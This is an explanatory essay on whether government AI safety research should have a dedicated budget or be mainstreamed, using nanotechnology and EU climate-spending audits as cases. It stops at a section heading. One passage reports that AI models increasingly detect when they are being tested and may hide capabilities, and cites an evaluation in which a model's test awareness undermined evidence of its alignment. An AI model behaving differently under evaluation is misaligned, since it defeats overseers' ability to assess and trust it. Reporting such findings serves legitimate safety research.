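# Should government AI safety research have its own budget or be spread across all AI programmes?

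## What it means to ring-fence or to mainstream safety research

Governments can fund research on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) in two ways. They can ring-fence it, which means giving it a budget that other programmes are not allowed to use. Or they can mainstream it, which means expecting every AI research programme to include safety in its ordinary work. Ministries and research agencies faced the same choice earlier over nanotechnology, climate change, medical ethics and gender equality, and auditors and evaluators have since checked what happened to the money in those fields.

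AI safety research is research meant mainly to find, understand or reduce harm from AI systems. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, list dozens of such projects. In an uplift study, researchers measure how much more a would-be attacker could do with an AI model than without it, for instance in making a biological weapon. Other teams build filters that remove weapons-related material from training data. Others design tests that stay accurate when the model can tell it is being tested and may hide what it can do. Researchers disagree about how far the field extends beyond this kind of work. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues for a broad definition that includes social harms, and *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) finds a large body of safety work on the everyday faults of present systems.

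Companies do some of this research themselves, but probably too little. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues point out in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that a firm that pays for a safety measure bears the whole cost while everybody shares the benefit, so each firm, and each country, has reason to wait for somebody else to pay. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) adds that exploratory safety research has early costs and its results benefit others, which is the standard case for public research grants. That case doesn't determine which budget the grants should come from. But the same incentive to wait can arise inside government, because a programme manager who spends on safety uses the programme's own funds while most of the benefit goes elsewhere.

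### Four routes for public money

A government can set up a separate institute with its own head, staff and budget. Britain has one, the UK AI Security Institute, which reports on its page *The Alignment Project* that it has recruited over 100 technical staff.

A named programme is smaller, a fund with its own title and purpose run by an existing body. The Alignment Project, for example, is part of the institute and pays outside researchers to work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably act as people intend. Its first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million, with money from companies and philanthropic funders as well as governments.

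Safety can also be one topic among many in a general programme. For example, Horizon Europe, the European Union's main research programme, includes the European Commission's call *Assessment methodologies for General Purpose AI capabilities and risks*. The call invites proposals on ways to assess what general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots, can do and what risks they pose.

The lightest way to mainstream safety research is to attach a condition to every grant. Horizon Europe requires applicants whose projects use or develop AI to describe the system's technical and social robustness in their proposals, according to text reproduced by ETP-Logistics, a European logistics platform. The requirement comes with no extra money.

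A dedicated line is a named sum in a budget that officials may spend only on one purpose, and it normally funds an institute or a named programme. A ring-fence is the rule that stops officials from moving that money to other uses. If the ring-fence is weak, the line still appears in the budget, but officials can easily spend the money elsewhere. Lawmakers can instead create a set-aside, which reserves a fixed share of a larger budget, such as 5 or 10 percent, for one purpose. Mainstreaming makes a priority part of every programme instead of giving it a programme of its own, and its purest form is a condition on every grant. A call for proposals within a general programme is harder to classify, because it may have its own sum, but the programme's managers decide whether there will ever be another call. A government can also combine a dedicated line with a duty on all other programmes, which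 development agencies call a twin-track approach.

### What each side can claim

Supporters of a dedicated line usually argue first that it makes spending visible. If a budget shows 10 million for safety this year and 6 million the next, any legislator can ask why. If safety were an unrecorded fraction of forty AI programmes, nobody outside them would notice the drop. The Alignment Project shows both the strength and the limit of this argument. In February 2026 the UK government announced, in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, that a second round would open that summer. According to the project's page, a similar programme is now unlikely in 2026. Being a named programme did not secure the second round, but it made the change of plan publicly visible.

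A ring-fence protects money more than a label does, because a minister who wants to spend it on something else has to change a rule first. Steady funding also lets an organisation build up specialists. An uplift study in biology needs people who understand both laboratory work and language models, and a general programme that funds one such study every few years has little reason to keep them on.

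Part of the case for mainstreaming is that a small share of a large general budget can match a flagship safety fund. In February 2026 the European Commission opened two Horizon Europe calls worth €307.3 million for AI and related technologies, as EU4Moldova reported in *Horizon Europe* (2026). If the funded projects devoted a tenth of that money to safety, it would come to about €31 million, roughly the size of the Alignment Project's first round. The calls also cover quantum technology, photonics and virtual worlds, so the AI share is smaller than the total.

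Timing also matters because training data has to be filtered before a model is trained. Casper and colleagues regard careful filtering as the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove from a model once its developer has released it for anyone to download. A safety institute may invent the filter, but the system's designers have to use it, and their money comes from the general programmes.

A separate budget line may even make those people less careful. A manager who knows that a safety institute exists can feel justified in turning down a safety proposal as someone else's job. The two budgets are also hard to separate. Blomquist and colleagues observe that some safety measures advance what AI systems can do, and that others require advanced systems. A safety team with no access to capability research might have little worth studying.

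### Why effort drains from what is hard to measure

Much of this disagreement depends on how people behave when they have two tasks and their superiors can measure only one. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) worked out the theory in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. One of their opening examples was the American argument over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would drill the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

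In the model, a principal (such as a school or a ministry) employs an agent (a teacher, or the manager of a research programme) who puts effort *t*₁ into one task and *t*₂ into another. The burden on the agent, *C*(*t*₁ + *t*₂), depends only on total effort, so an hour is equally tiring whichever task it goes to. The principal cannot observe effort directly, but has an imperfect measure of it for task 1, *x* = *t*₁ + noise, and none for task 2. The agent's pay is therefore β + α*x*, a fixed sum plus a bonus proportional to the measure.

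An extra hour is equally demanding on either task, but it now earns the agent α on task 1 and nothing on task 2. So for any bonus above zero, the agent puts all the effort into task 1, and *t*₂ falls to zero. A bigger bonus increases the effort on task 1 but leaves *t*₂ at zero.

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, agents work willingly up to a point even without a bonus, and within that range they do not mind how they split their time. This leads to the paper's best-known result, that the best bonus is zero if the whole job is worthless without the unmeasured task, because an agent on a flat wage will follow instructions about both tasks.

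Another solution is to divide the tasks between agents. With two agents and many tasks, the best arrangement in the model gives one agent all the hardest-to-measure tasks and the other all the easiest-to-measure ones. The principal can then offer strong rewards for the measurable work without drawing effort away from the rest, and give weaker incentives to the agent doing the hard-to-measure work. In government, this would mean a general AI programme that keeps competing for publications and benchmark scores, alongside a safety institute with a steady grant and no such targets.

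The theory fits AI if safety is harder to measure than capability, which is probably true for the most advanced models. Developers have a steady supply of capability benchmarks, though many are flawed. On the safety side, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, found that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. Casper and colleagues cite a test of Anthropic's Claude 4.6 by the evaluation group Apollo Research. The model remarked so often that it was being tested that Apollo concluded its results were not reliable evidence of the model's alignment. Not all safety work is this hard to measure. Casper and colleagues consider the science of keeping child sexual abuse material out of training data comparatively mature, and see getting developers to adopt it as the main obstacle. Mainstreaming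 would do less harm to work that outsiders can check so easily.

Advocates of mainstreaming can also find support in the model. Effort drains away from the unmeasured task because the tasks compete for the agent's time. Where work on one task makes the other easier, a reward for the measured task raises effort on both. This depends on the agent's own costs, not on how much the principal values having both results together. A ministry may value a capable system more if it is also safe, but that doesn't give the researcher more time for safety work. A robotics team that cannot run its experiments until the robot stops hitting things has its own reason to work on safety, while a language-model team that would have to give up a month for an uplift study has no such reason.

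Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledged that their model exaggerates how freely an employer can sort tasks into jobs, since producing output and maintaining its quality cannot always be separated. This seems to be the main difficulty with giving all safety work to an institute, because the safety of a system still being designed looks much more like quality than like a separate product.

### Agencies with too many goals

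Biber (2009), a legal scholar at Berkeley, applied similar reasoning to the US government in *Too Many Things to Do*. He argued that agencies systematically underperform on goals that are hard to measure and that interfere with more measurable ones. Because Congress sets budgets and holds unpleasant hearings according to what it can see, this distortion can arise even where officials want what Congress wants, without industry capture or disloyal staff. His main example is the US Forest Service, which had to both produce timber and protect wildlife, and favoured timber for decades.

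One remedy is to split the agency. In 1974 Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both developed nuclear technology and regulated its safety. Congress gave safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and research and development to what became the Department of Energy. One possible gain, according to Biber, is that an agency with a single mission can hire and train specialists for that mission. But Biber expected splitting to be of limited use because many goals depend on one another. Separate agencies for logging, mining, grazing and recreation on the same land would need another agency to coordinate them, and that agency would face all the same conflicts as before.

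Congress has also tried something close to mainstreaming. The National Environmental Policy Act, which became law on 1 January 1970, requires every federal agency to write a detailed statement of environmental effects before taking any major action that would significantly affect the environment. By 2002, agencies were writing about 500 full statements and 50,000 shorter assessments a year.

Biber found the evidence on what these statements achieved ambiguous. To comply with the law, agencies such as the Army Corps of Engineers hired environmental specialists, and projects they had already decided on became somewhat less harmful. The law had much less influence on which projects agencies chose to plan. Some agencies kept the new specialists well away from decisions, or paid consultants to write the statements. The law worked best where agencies faced outside pressure, much of it from the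 courts, because opponents could sue an agency that skipped the procedure. By contrast, a sentence about robustness in a grant form is ordinarily enforced only by the reviewers who read the proposal.

### How much of a dedicated line is new

An agency can spend a dedicated line on safety down to the last penny and still add little to the total. Additionality is the part of the line that is new effort, after subtracting what other programmes stop spending on the same purpose:

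new effort = dedicated line − what other programmes withdraw

Suppose an agency spends 6 million a year on safety through its general AI programmes, and parliament then gives it a dedicated safety budget of 10 million. The managers of the general programmes see that safety now has its own funding and let their spending on it fall to 1 million. The minister can truthfully announce a safety budget of 10 million, but total spending on safety has risen by only 5 million, from 6 to 11 million.

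Even if the general programmes had withdrawn all their safety funding, this agency would have gained 4 million. Smaller lines are riskier. With a line of 5 million, a complete withdrawal would reduce the total from 6 million to 5 million, and the agency would do less safety research than it did the year before.

The figures needed for this calculation are often missing. An agency that mainstreams safety may never have counted the original 6 million. The calculation should also subtract only spending that stopped because of the ring-fenced line. If the general programmes would have cut safety spending to 4 million anyway, the line caused a fall of 3 million, and the new effort is 7 million.

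### Three tests

Three tests help to compare these arrangements. The tracking test is whether an outsider can find out how much money went to safety and what work it paid for, and can distinguish this from existing work that officials have relabelled as safety. The accountability test is whether a particular person or body must answer for the result and faces some consequence if the work does not happen. The dilution test is whether safety loses money, expertise or attention when it becomes one aim among many, which can happen in a general programme or in an institute that takes on other duties.

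## Safety research in the US nanotechnology programme

Nanotechnology is the engineering of matter at a scale of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres. A sheet of paper is about 100,000 nanometres thick. Substances can behave differently at this scale. For example, copper becomes transparent, and gold, which is normally inert, becomes a catalyst. Manufacturers began putting nanomaterials into clothing, cosmetics and food packaging, while toxicologists worried that particles small enough to enter a cell might harm it.

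The United States set up the National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI) in 2001 to speed up the development of nanotechnology. The initiative coordinated 25 federal agencies, but the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, explained in *Nanotechnology* (2008) that the initiative had no research money of its own and could not tell an agency what to study. Thirteen of the agencies had budgets for nanotechnology research, and eight of those spent some of the money on environmental, health and safety risks. A working group of 16 agencies discussed risk research regularly, but it had no power over budgets either.

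The share of its nanotechnology budget that an agency spent on risk research depended largely on its mission. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, which studies dangers at work, spent its whole nanotechnology budget on risk research, and the Environmental Protection Agency spent 82 percent. The National Science Foundation, which funds basic research across the sciences, spent only 6 percent, but its budget was so large that this made up more than half of all federal nanotechnology risk research.

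Each year the agencies reported to the White House budget office how much they had spent on each category of nanotechnology research. From 2005 they reported risk research separately, defining it as work whose primary purpose was to understand and address risks from the technology. The budget office looked at each agency's totals, not at individual projects. For fiscal year 2006 the agencies reported $37.7 million of risk research, or 3 percent of the $1.3 billion they spent on nanotechnology.

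### What the auditors found in 2008

GAO reviewed all 119 projects that the five agencies responsible for 96 percent of this risk research had counted as risk research. Its staff assessed the projects independently of one another, using abstracts and grant applications. They discussed doubtful cases with the agency concerned and changed their judgement where the agency could support its classification.

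The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) concluded that 22 of the 119 projects were not mainly about the risks of nanotechnology. These projects had cost about $6.5 million, or 18 percent of the reported total. GAO rounded this share up to "about 20 percent" in its summary. The other 97 projects had cost $30.5 million.

Most of the misfiled projects used nanotechnology to deal with other dangers. Researchers were developing better filters for water and gases, ways to clean up contaminated soil, and sensors to detect toxic gas in workplaces. This work concerned health and the environment, but a team that designs a nanomaterial to clean a polluted aquifer may never study whether the material itself harms fish.

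Twenty of the 22 projects belonged to the National Science Foundation and accounted for 30 percent of the money it had reported as risk research. The other two belonged to the occupational safety institute. GAO found no errors among the 30 projects of the remaining three agencies.

Projects can be relabelled without any intention to deceive, and here the cause was mostly bookkeeping. Until 2004 the NNI had a category for environmental improvement, and many of the projects had started under it. The new categories introduced in 2005 had no place for them, so programme managers put them under environment, health and safety as the nearest fit. The agencies also had no guidance on how to divide a project between two categories. The National Science Foundation, for instance, funded 16 large research centres, many of which did some risk research alongside much other work, and it had to estimate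 how much of each centre's funding to count as risk research.

The count also left out research that did bear on risk. The Food and Drug Administration had no research budget for nanotechnology, but between 2004 and 2007 it paid for 15 studies out of its operating funds, including one on whether particles in sunscreen pass through the skin. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) learned how toxic certain particles were while developing ways to deliver drugs, and reported that work under other headings. Robinson (2008), in *Nanotechnology*, told a Senate subcommittee that GAO could not quantify this additional research because the agencies did not systematically track it. The true total may therefore have been lower or higher than $37.7 million.

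GAO was more positive about how the agencies worked together. Officials at all eight agencies it interviewed were satisfied with the working group, and many said that it let regulators hear about research early enough to influence it. Agencies also applied their own expertise to the group's priorities. NIH had a large role in those for human health, and the occupational safety institute had a large role in those for exposure. A single nanotechnology safety office might have struggled to match these advantages of mainstreaming.

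Still, the combined portfolio had gaps. In August 2007 the working group published a list of 25 priority research needs. In GAO's breakdown of the 97 projects that were genuinely about risk, six of those needs had no project, including the general public's exposure to products containing nanomaterials. The agencies had not ignored the list, since the projects were already under way when it came out. But important research can be left undone when each agency follows its own mission and nobody is responsible for the whole portfolio.

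GAO made one recommendation, that the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) should give agencies better guidance on what to report as risk research. OSTP's director, John Marburger, replied that agencies already had more detailed guidance on this than on perhaps any other area of federal research. He also argued that small differences in reporting did not harm coordination, which GAO had praised. OSTP agreed only to discuss the matter with the agencies.

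### Seven figures for one year

The Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, a research group outside government at the Woodrow Wilson International Center for Scholars in Washington, had meanwhile made its own count. It kept a public inventory of risk research and graded each project by its relevance. "High" meant that all or most of the project was explicitly about the implications of nanotechnology for health, safety or the environment. "Substantial" covered work with another aim that was clearly relevant to risk, such as an instrument that could also help to assess hazards. The two lower grades were "some" and "marginal".

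In *The National Nanotechnology Initiative Amendments Act of 2008*, Maynard (2008), the group's chief science adviser, applied these grades to 246 projects listed in the NNI's February 2008 risk research strategy. The strategy put 2006 spending at $68 million, compared with $37.7 million in the budget reports. Maynard found only 62 of the projects highly relevant, and these cost about $13 million. The list included the National High Magnetic Field Laboratory, a general research facility that the inventory lists as marginal.

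| What the count included | Counted by | Spending in 2006 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Projects in the NNI's risk research strategy | NNI | 68 |
| Projects of high or substantial relevance, full inventory | Maynard | 37.8 |
| Research that agencies reported as mainly about risk | NNI | 37.7 |
| Projects at five agencies that auditors accepted as mainly about risk | GAO | 30.5 |
| Projects of high or substantial relevance on the NNI's list | Maynard | 28.9 |
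| Projects of high relevance, full inventory | Maynard | 20.4 |
| Projects of high relevance on the NNI's list | Maynard | 12.8 |

The highest figure is more than five times the lowest, and most of the difference comes from the definition. Maynard accepted that all 246 projects had some bearing on safety and that the NNI was right to list them, but complained that the strategy gave neither a grade nor a cost for each project, so nobody could check the total. The inventory published its grades and most of the costs, so readers could dispute them. For example, the projects it listed as highly relevant included a $948,159 programme on "border asthma" whose title does not mention nanotechnology.

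The group's own figures also varied. In *Federal nanotech risk research plan still comes up short* (2008), its director, David Rejeski, put the share of highly relevant projects at 40 percent. Two months later, Maynard's count put it at 25 percent. The earlier figure may have included projects of substantial relevance, which would bring the share to about 39 percent.

The choice of figure mattered politically. In April 2008 the group announced that *Europe spends nearly twice as much as US on nanotech risk research* (2008), comparing about $24 million in Europe with $13 million in the United States. But the American figure covered only projects on the NNI's list. The full inventory included highly relevant American projects that the NNI had missed, which brought US spending to $20.4 million, not far behind Europe.

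### The proposal to reserve 10 percent

In April 2008 the House of Representatives' science committee discussed a draft bill that would have reserved at least 10 percent of the NNI's total budget for risk research. The budget request for 2009 was $1.5 billion, so the minimum would have been about $150 million, twice the $76 million that the White House was proposing for risk research.

Bart Gordon, chairman of the House Committee on Science and Technology, argued for it at the hearing recorded in *The National Nanotechnology Initiative Amendments Act of 2008* (2008). He said the NNI had recognised the need for risk research from the beginning but had been slow to produce a well-designed and properly funded programme. He also appealed to industry's interests, saying that public fear had damaged nuclear power and genetically modified food, and that companies were holding back because they did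 not know what future safety rules would require.

Maynard supported the 10 percent rule and estimated, from an earlier review of research needs, that at least $50 million a year should go to specific questions that regulators and companies urgently needed answered. The rest would fund more exploratory work within an overall strategy. Maynard's strongest point was that most nanotechnology money sat outside the agencies that needed it for safety research. The Environmental Protection Agency and the occupational safety institute were overstretched, and the regulators of drugs and consumer products had no listed budget for this research. Without a common fund, nobody could move money to them. This is a better argument for a central budget than for a percentage, since a 10 percent rule could leave every dollar in the agency that already had it.

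Floyd Kvamme, co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, told the committee that the floor was "problematic in both practice and principle". In practice, he said, Congress funded each agency separately, the NNI had no budget from which to reserve anything, and many projects could not be classed as wholly about risk or wholly about something else. In principle, he argued, 10 percent was arbitrary, and funding should follow from the gaps scientists identified.

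Two Republican members, Ralph Hall and Vernon Ehlers, had milder doubts. Hall did not want risk research to grow at the expense of the other parts of the programme. Ehlers welcomed more attention to risk but also wanted to allow safety research within product development, because each nanomaterial may behave differently and a separate study may reveal little about the next product.

Kvamme was right that nobody had derived the 10 percent figure from a list of needed studies, and Maynard's costed estimate covered only a third of that amount. The objection about classification is weaker, because if officials cannot separate risk research from other research, the government's own figure of 5 percent for the coming year is as doubtful as any 10 percent floor. Kvamme maintained that the existing categories were good enough for policy and planning, although GAO had found a few weeks earlier that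 almost a fifth of the money was in the wrong category.

Neither side said much about the further risk that agencies could have met much of a 10 percent floor by relabelling existing work. The NNI had already identified $68 million of more or less relevant work in 2006, about 5 percent of its total, without funding any new studies. The auditors had just shown how easily the category of safety research could be stretched, and a floor would have given agencies a reason to stretch it further.

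The White House opposed the floor, and the committee left it out of the bill it approved on 7 May, as Physics Today reported in *Lawmakers fret over health, safety impacts of nanotechnology* (2008). The bill, the U.S. Congress's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Amendments Act of 2008* (2008), would still have addressed the tracking problem by creating a public database describing each risk project and naming the agency that paid for it. In *House Amends Nano Law to Strengthen Focus on Health, Environmental Risks* (2008), the advocacy group Environmental Defense Fund welcomed the bill's passage through the House, mainly for its changes to planning and decision-making.

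The House vote was 407 to 6, but the Senate never acted on its own version, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2010). Two years later, a House committee added new amendments to a larger science bill, but Congress removed them before passing it, according to the Service's 2013 report of the same title. The database proposal also failed, although it was far less controversial than the floor.

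### Growth without a set-aside

The share of funding that went to risk research kept rising without a mandate, as Kvamme had predicted. GAO's *Nanotechnology* (2012), a second audit, reported that spending on risk research had grown from about $38 million in 2006 to $90 million in 2010, or about 5 percent of the NNI's $1.9 billion total.

The auditors again reviewed individual projects, this time 236 at seven agencies. For 43 of them, or 18 percent, which had cost $15.5 million, it was unclear whether risk was the main subject. Twenty of these were at the National Science Foundation, whose officials told GAO that they counted any project with some relevance to risk, although the definition required studying risk to be the primary aim. The problem had also spread to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, where six of the 11 projects were unclear, and to the Food and Drug Administration,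 where nine of the 29 were. At the FDA, the auditors often could not tell whether a drug study was about safety or effectiveness.

Relabelling does not explain the growth, though. Spending on projects that GAO accepted as risk research rose from $30.5 million in 2006 to $76 million in 2010. About $4 million of the 2010 total came from two agencies whose projects the first audit had not counted, and up to $8 million was temporary stimulus money. Prices also rose by somewhat more than a tenth. After these corrections, spending on risk research still grew by around 80 percent.

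Mainstreaming alone does not explain this growth. In those years Congress held repeated hearings, auditors examined the figures, and an outside group published embarrassing comparisons with Europe. The threat of a 10 percent floor may also have encouraged agencies to spend more, though they were already planning an increase to $59 million for 2008 before the committee discussed the draft bill. Spending can clearly rise without a set-aside when powerful people are watching, but whether it would have risen without that scrutiny is much less certain.

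A fixed share of the budget would not have fully protected safety research either, because it shrinks when the total does. The NNI's overall funding fell by 22.2 percent between 2010 and 2015, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nanotechnology* (2015).

Comparing agencies or years also remained difficult because agencies reported their spending differently. GAO found that some reported the money Congress had authorised them to commit, while others reported the money they had actually committed. When only part of a project concerned risk, the National Science Foundation counted just that part, while NIH assigned each whole project or subproject to one category. The occupational safety institute counted all its nanotechnology work as risk research because that matched its mission, even though the mission included using nanotechnology to solve other safety problems.

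Four years after the first audit, OSTP had still not issued new guidance. The only written rules were short definitions in a budget circular, which did not cover how to tell whether a project was "primarily" about risk or how to treat environmental uses of the technology. GAO eventually closed its 2008 recommendation as not implemented.

The second audit recommended that OSTP coordinate work on targets for risk research and on cost estimates for the necessary studies. In June 2016 an NNI official told GAO that no such estimates existed, and that no targets had been published beyond those in two earlier planning documents. GAO also closed both of these recommendations as not implemented. The arrangement did badly on accountability because the auditors could only advise, the NNI could not give agencies orders, and the one office that could have written better rules did not think they were needed.

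### The same confusion in AI

An error much like the one GAO found could occur in AI. Suppose that one team trains a model to spot intruders in a hospital's computer network, and another tests whether an attacker can trick the hospital's AI assistant into revealing patient records. Only the second team is studying the security of AI itself. A grants office that searches its files for "AI" and "security" will find both projects and may count them together.

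Only the second project is AI safety research. A simple test is whether the danger would exist without the technology. Contaminated soil would still need cleaning without nanomaterials, and hackers would still attack hospitals without AI. But an AI assistant can leak records only in a hospital that uses one.

Some projects will be hard to classify. A filter that uses AI to catch fraudulent emails written by AI applies AI to security and also reduces a harm that AI has made worse. A diagnostic model that makes fewer mistakes is both safer and more useful, so its safety and usefulness are hard to study separately, as are a drug's safety and effectiveness. Some safety work will also go uncounted, such as a robotics team's efforts to stop its machine hitting people, just as NIH's findings on toxicity went uncounted within its research on drug delivery.

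Keyword searches cannot reliably identify safety research. GAO found that NIH had compiled its list of risk projects with a keyword search, which missed part of at least one project. GAO's auditors had to read project descriptions and question the agencies, and a funder of AI research could do the same for a sample of the grants it classes as safety research. But the auditors could judge only the projects that agencies had already classed as risk research, so a funder would also have to sample its other AI grants to find safety work filed elsewhere.

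## Climate spending targets in the European Union budget

The US Congress never adopted the 10 percent floor for nanotechnology risk research, so nobody found out how agencies would have met it. The European Union (EU) did adopt a similar target for climate spending and applied it to its whole budget. *Climate spending in the 2014-2020 EU budget* (2022), a report by the EU's external auditor, the European Court of Auditors, traces the target's history. The European Commission, which proposes and manages the EU's seven-year budgets, announced in 2011 that at least 20 percent of the 2014 to 2020 budget should go to climate action. The European Parliament backed the target in 2012, and national leaders agreed to it in 2013.

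The target came to about €215 billion. A single climate fund of that size would have had to take money from farmers, poorer regions and transport projects, whose funding national governments defend fiercely. A target was probably easier to agree on, because each programme could keep its money as long as part of it also served the climate. Mainstreaming also made practical sense because farms, railways and power lines all affect emissions, and the EU was already paying for them. A separate fund might have paid farmers to plant trees while the farm budget paid them to keep more cattle.

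The EU combined climate spending across its wider budget with a dedicated environment programme called LIFE, but LIFE was far smaller. The climate spending the EU reported for 2014 to 2020 was about forty times LIFE's current budget, which is €5.4 billion according to IDDRI, a French research institute.

### How the tags work

The Commission had to decide how much of a railway's cost to count as climate spending, because railways carry commuters and freight as well as reducing emissions. It adapted the Rio markers, labels that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) introduced in 1998 to show which foreign aid projects served the Rio environmental treaties.

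Officials first split each programme into items. They give an item a coefficient of 100 percent if they expect it to contribute significantly to climate objectives, 40 percent if they expect a moderate contribution, and 0 percent if they expect little or none. Then they multiply the cost of each item by its coefficient and add up the results:

climate spending = 100% × significant items + 40% × moderate items + 0% × everything else

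Dividing this sum by the whole budget gives the share that the Commission compares with its target.

Suppose the EU spends €100 million on modernising a railway. If the money comes from the Connecting Europe Facility, which pays for cross-border transport and energy links, the coefficient is 100 percent and the Commission counts all €100 million as climate spending. If it comes from the regional funds, the coefficient for a similar railway is 40 percent and the Commission counts €40 million. If the EU also spends €100 million each on a school and a road, both with a coefficient of 0, the climate share of the €300 million package is 33 percent when the Facility funds the railway and 13 percent when the regional funds do.

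The 40 percent figure is only a convention. The OECD had designed its markers to give a rough idea of climate funding in aid, not exact amounts, and the Commission turned them into percentages. The Commission valued the method for being easy to apply and creating little paperwork.

The EU's tags have no negative coefficient, so a road that increases traffic counts the same as a school. The French government, by contrast, marks harmful spending as well in its national budget, of which it classed 6.6 percent as favourable to the environment and 1.7 percent as unfavourable. The EU's tags also combine spending on cutting emissions with spending on preparing for a hotter climate, so the total doesn't show how much went to each. Officials assign the tags according to what they expect a project to do, and have no system for checking afterwards what it did.

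### An overstatement of a third

In June 2021 the Commission reported that it had met the target, with €216 billion of climate spending, or 20.1 percent of the budget. The European Court of Auditors tested this claim using the same three coefficients, checking which one the evidence supported for each large item. It covered every programme that accounted for more than 2 percent of the reported total, and drew on scientific studies, the Commission's own evaluations, earlier audits and samples of individual projects.

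The EU's auditors concluded that the Commission had overstated climate spending by at least €72 billion. That left about €144 billion, or 13 percent of the budget. The auditors called their figures indicative, but they stated plainly in their press release, *EU budget's contribution to climate action overstated* (2022), that the EU had missed its target. The overstatement was a third of the reported climate spending, compared with the 18 percent of nanotechnology money that US auditors found in the wrong category in their first review.

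| Item | Reported as climate spending (€ billion) | Likely overstatement (€ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary farm subsidies | 17.5 | 17.5 |
| Payments to farms in areas with natural constraints | 16.1 | 16.1 |
| Village renewal and local development | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| Environmental and climate schemes on farms | 15.7 | 9.4 |
| Organic farming | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| Railways under the Connecting Europe Facility | 15.3 | 9.2 |
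| Electricity networks under the Connecting Europe Facility | 2.8 | 1.7 |

Farm and rural programmes account for €59 billion of the overstatement, or more than 80 percent. Some of the climate tags were hard to defend. In a sample of 17 village renewal projects, ten were for local roads and only two had a link to climate action. Only one of 78 sampled local development projects had such a link.

Other corrections were matters of judgement. The auditors cut the coefficient for railways to the 40 percent that the regional funds used. Trains are among the cleanest forms of transport, but building a railway causes emissions that can take five years to several decades to offset. One could argue instead that the regional funds had set their coefficient too low. Even if the Commission was right about every railway and power line, the climate share would still be only about 14 percent.

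The auditors also examined 24 projects in Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme at the time, and found that nine had a weaker link to climate than their coefficients implied. Those nine alone had inflated the programme's climate total by about €0.3 billion, or 1 percent. Ten aviation research projects had received different coefficients although their descriptions and aims were similar, which suggests that research managers, like transport officials, had trouble applying the tags consistently.

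### Why farm subsidies counted as climate spending

Agriculture accounted for half of the climate spending that the Commission reported. The largest amount, €28 billion, was for "greening", a part of the subsidy that most farmers could receive only if they followed certain environmental practices. The auditors let this figure stand because the law on greening mentioned climate objectives, which was enough under the Commission's method. Yet the Commission had published an evaluation that described greening's effect on emissions as "highly uncertain, but probably low". Other studies found that greening had changed farming on only 2 to 5 percent of farmland, because most farmers already met the requirements. If the auditors had also removed greening, the climate share would have fallen to about 11 percent.

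The Commission also counted part of the ordinary subsidy. Farmers receiving it must obey rules on soil, food safety and animal welfare, and can lose some of the money if they break them. The Commission estimated this penalty at 20 percent of the subsidy and gave that portion a coefficient of 40 percent. It therefore counted €8 of every €100 of ordinary subsidy as climate spending, for a total of €17.5 billion. The auditors replied that real penalties were far below 20 percent, that many farmers who broke the rules only received a warning, and that small farmers faced no penalty at all. A contribution of 8 percent was also insignificant by the Commission's own standard, so the coefficient should have been 0.

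Meanwhile, greenhouse gas emissions from EU farms had not fallen since 2010. Subsidies help farms keep producing, and cattle in particular emit a lot of greenhouse gas. Modelling studies suggest that farm emissions would be 2.5 to 4.2 percent lower without direct payments, though higher emissions outside the EU would offset part of that reduction. Payments for farming in difficult areas help prevent wildfires by keeping people on the land, but they also keep livestock on land that might otherwise return to forest.

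Flat emissions do not prove that all the tags were wrong. Emissions might have risen without the greener schemes, and some of the money was meant to help farmers cope with climate change. But the tags reflect only the benefit of a steady income, which helps a farm survive a drought but can also keep an unviable farm going and delay the changes that a warmer climate requires.

### Planned money and spent money

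Governments first plan to spend a sum, then commit it to particular projects, and pay it out as work proceeds. The amount can shrink at each stage because projects run late or never start. For most programmes, the Commission based its climate figures on planned or committed amounts. If builders abandon a €100 million railway after spending €60 million, the full €100 million can still count towards the climate total.

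The auditors warned that planned money left unspent could inflate the total further, and asked the Commission to report how much went unused. They didn't estimate the unspent amount for the whole budget, so the 13 percent may itself be too high.

The European Social Fund, which pays for training and employment projects, was an exception, since the Commission counted the fund's actual spending. Its climate figure rose from an expected €1.1 billion to €5.5 billion because national authorities labelled more projects as climate-relevant than the Commission had foreseen. But €1.5 billion of that was the member states' own money, which should not have been in an EU total.

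The Commission also changed some tags retroactively. The law did not fix the coefficients for most programmes outside the regional and rural funds. The Commission recalculated the climate contribution of the Connecting Europe Facility's projects using the more generous coefficients planned for the next budget, which raised it from €11 billion to €21 billion. Without the extra €10 billion, the EU would have reported about 19 percent and missed its target. There is no proof that the Commission changed the tags to meet the target, but an organisation that sets the tags, spends the money and announces the result will face that suspicion.

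### The Commission's reply

The auditors had made many of these criticisms before, and the Commission had already answered them. In 2016 it rejected a recommendation to monitor the results of climate projects, saying this would burden the member states. It gave a similar reason for not separating money for cutting emissions from money for adapting to climate change. It also declined to assess every year how farm measures affect emissions, arguing that a meaningful assessment needs several years of data.

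These concerns are reasonable, since measuring the emissions from millions of farms would be expensive and one bad harvest can distort a year's figures. But they do not explain why the Commission could not correct a coefficient that its own evaluations had undermined. In 2019 the auditors asked it to lower the inflated coefficients for rural development. The Commission only partly accepted, saying that the method had to stay stable until the budget period ended, but it did not apply this rule to the Connecting Europe Facility.

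For 2021 to 2027 the EU raised the target to 30 percent. Laws now also set targets for individual programmes, including 60 percent for the Connecting Europe Facility and 35 percent for Horizon Europe. The Commission refined some coefficients and said it was working to treat similar projects alike. The European Court of Auditors welcomed some of these changes but expected most of the old problems to continue, because some coefficients still lacked a good justification and railways were still treated inconsistently.

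### The pandemic recovery fund

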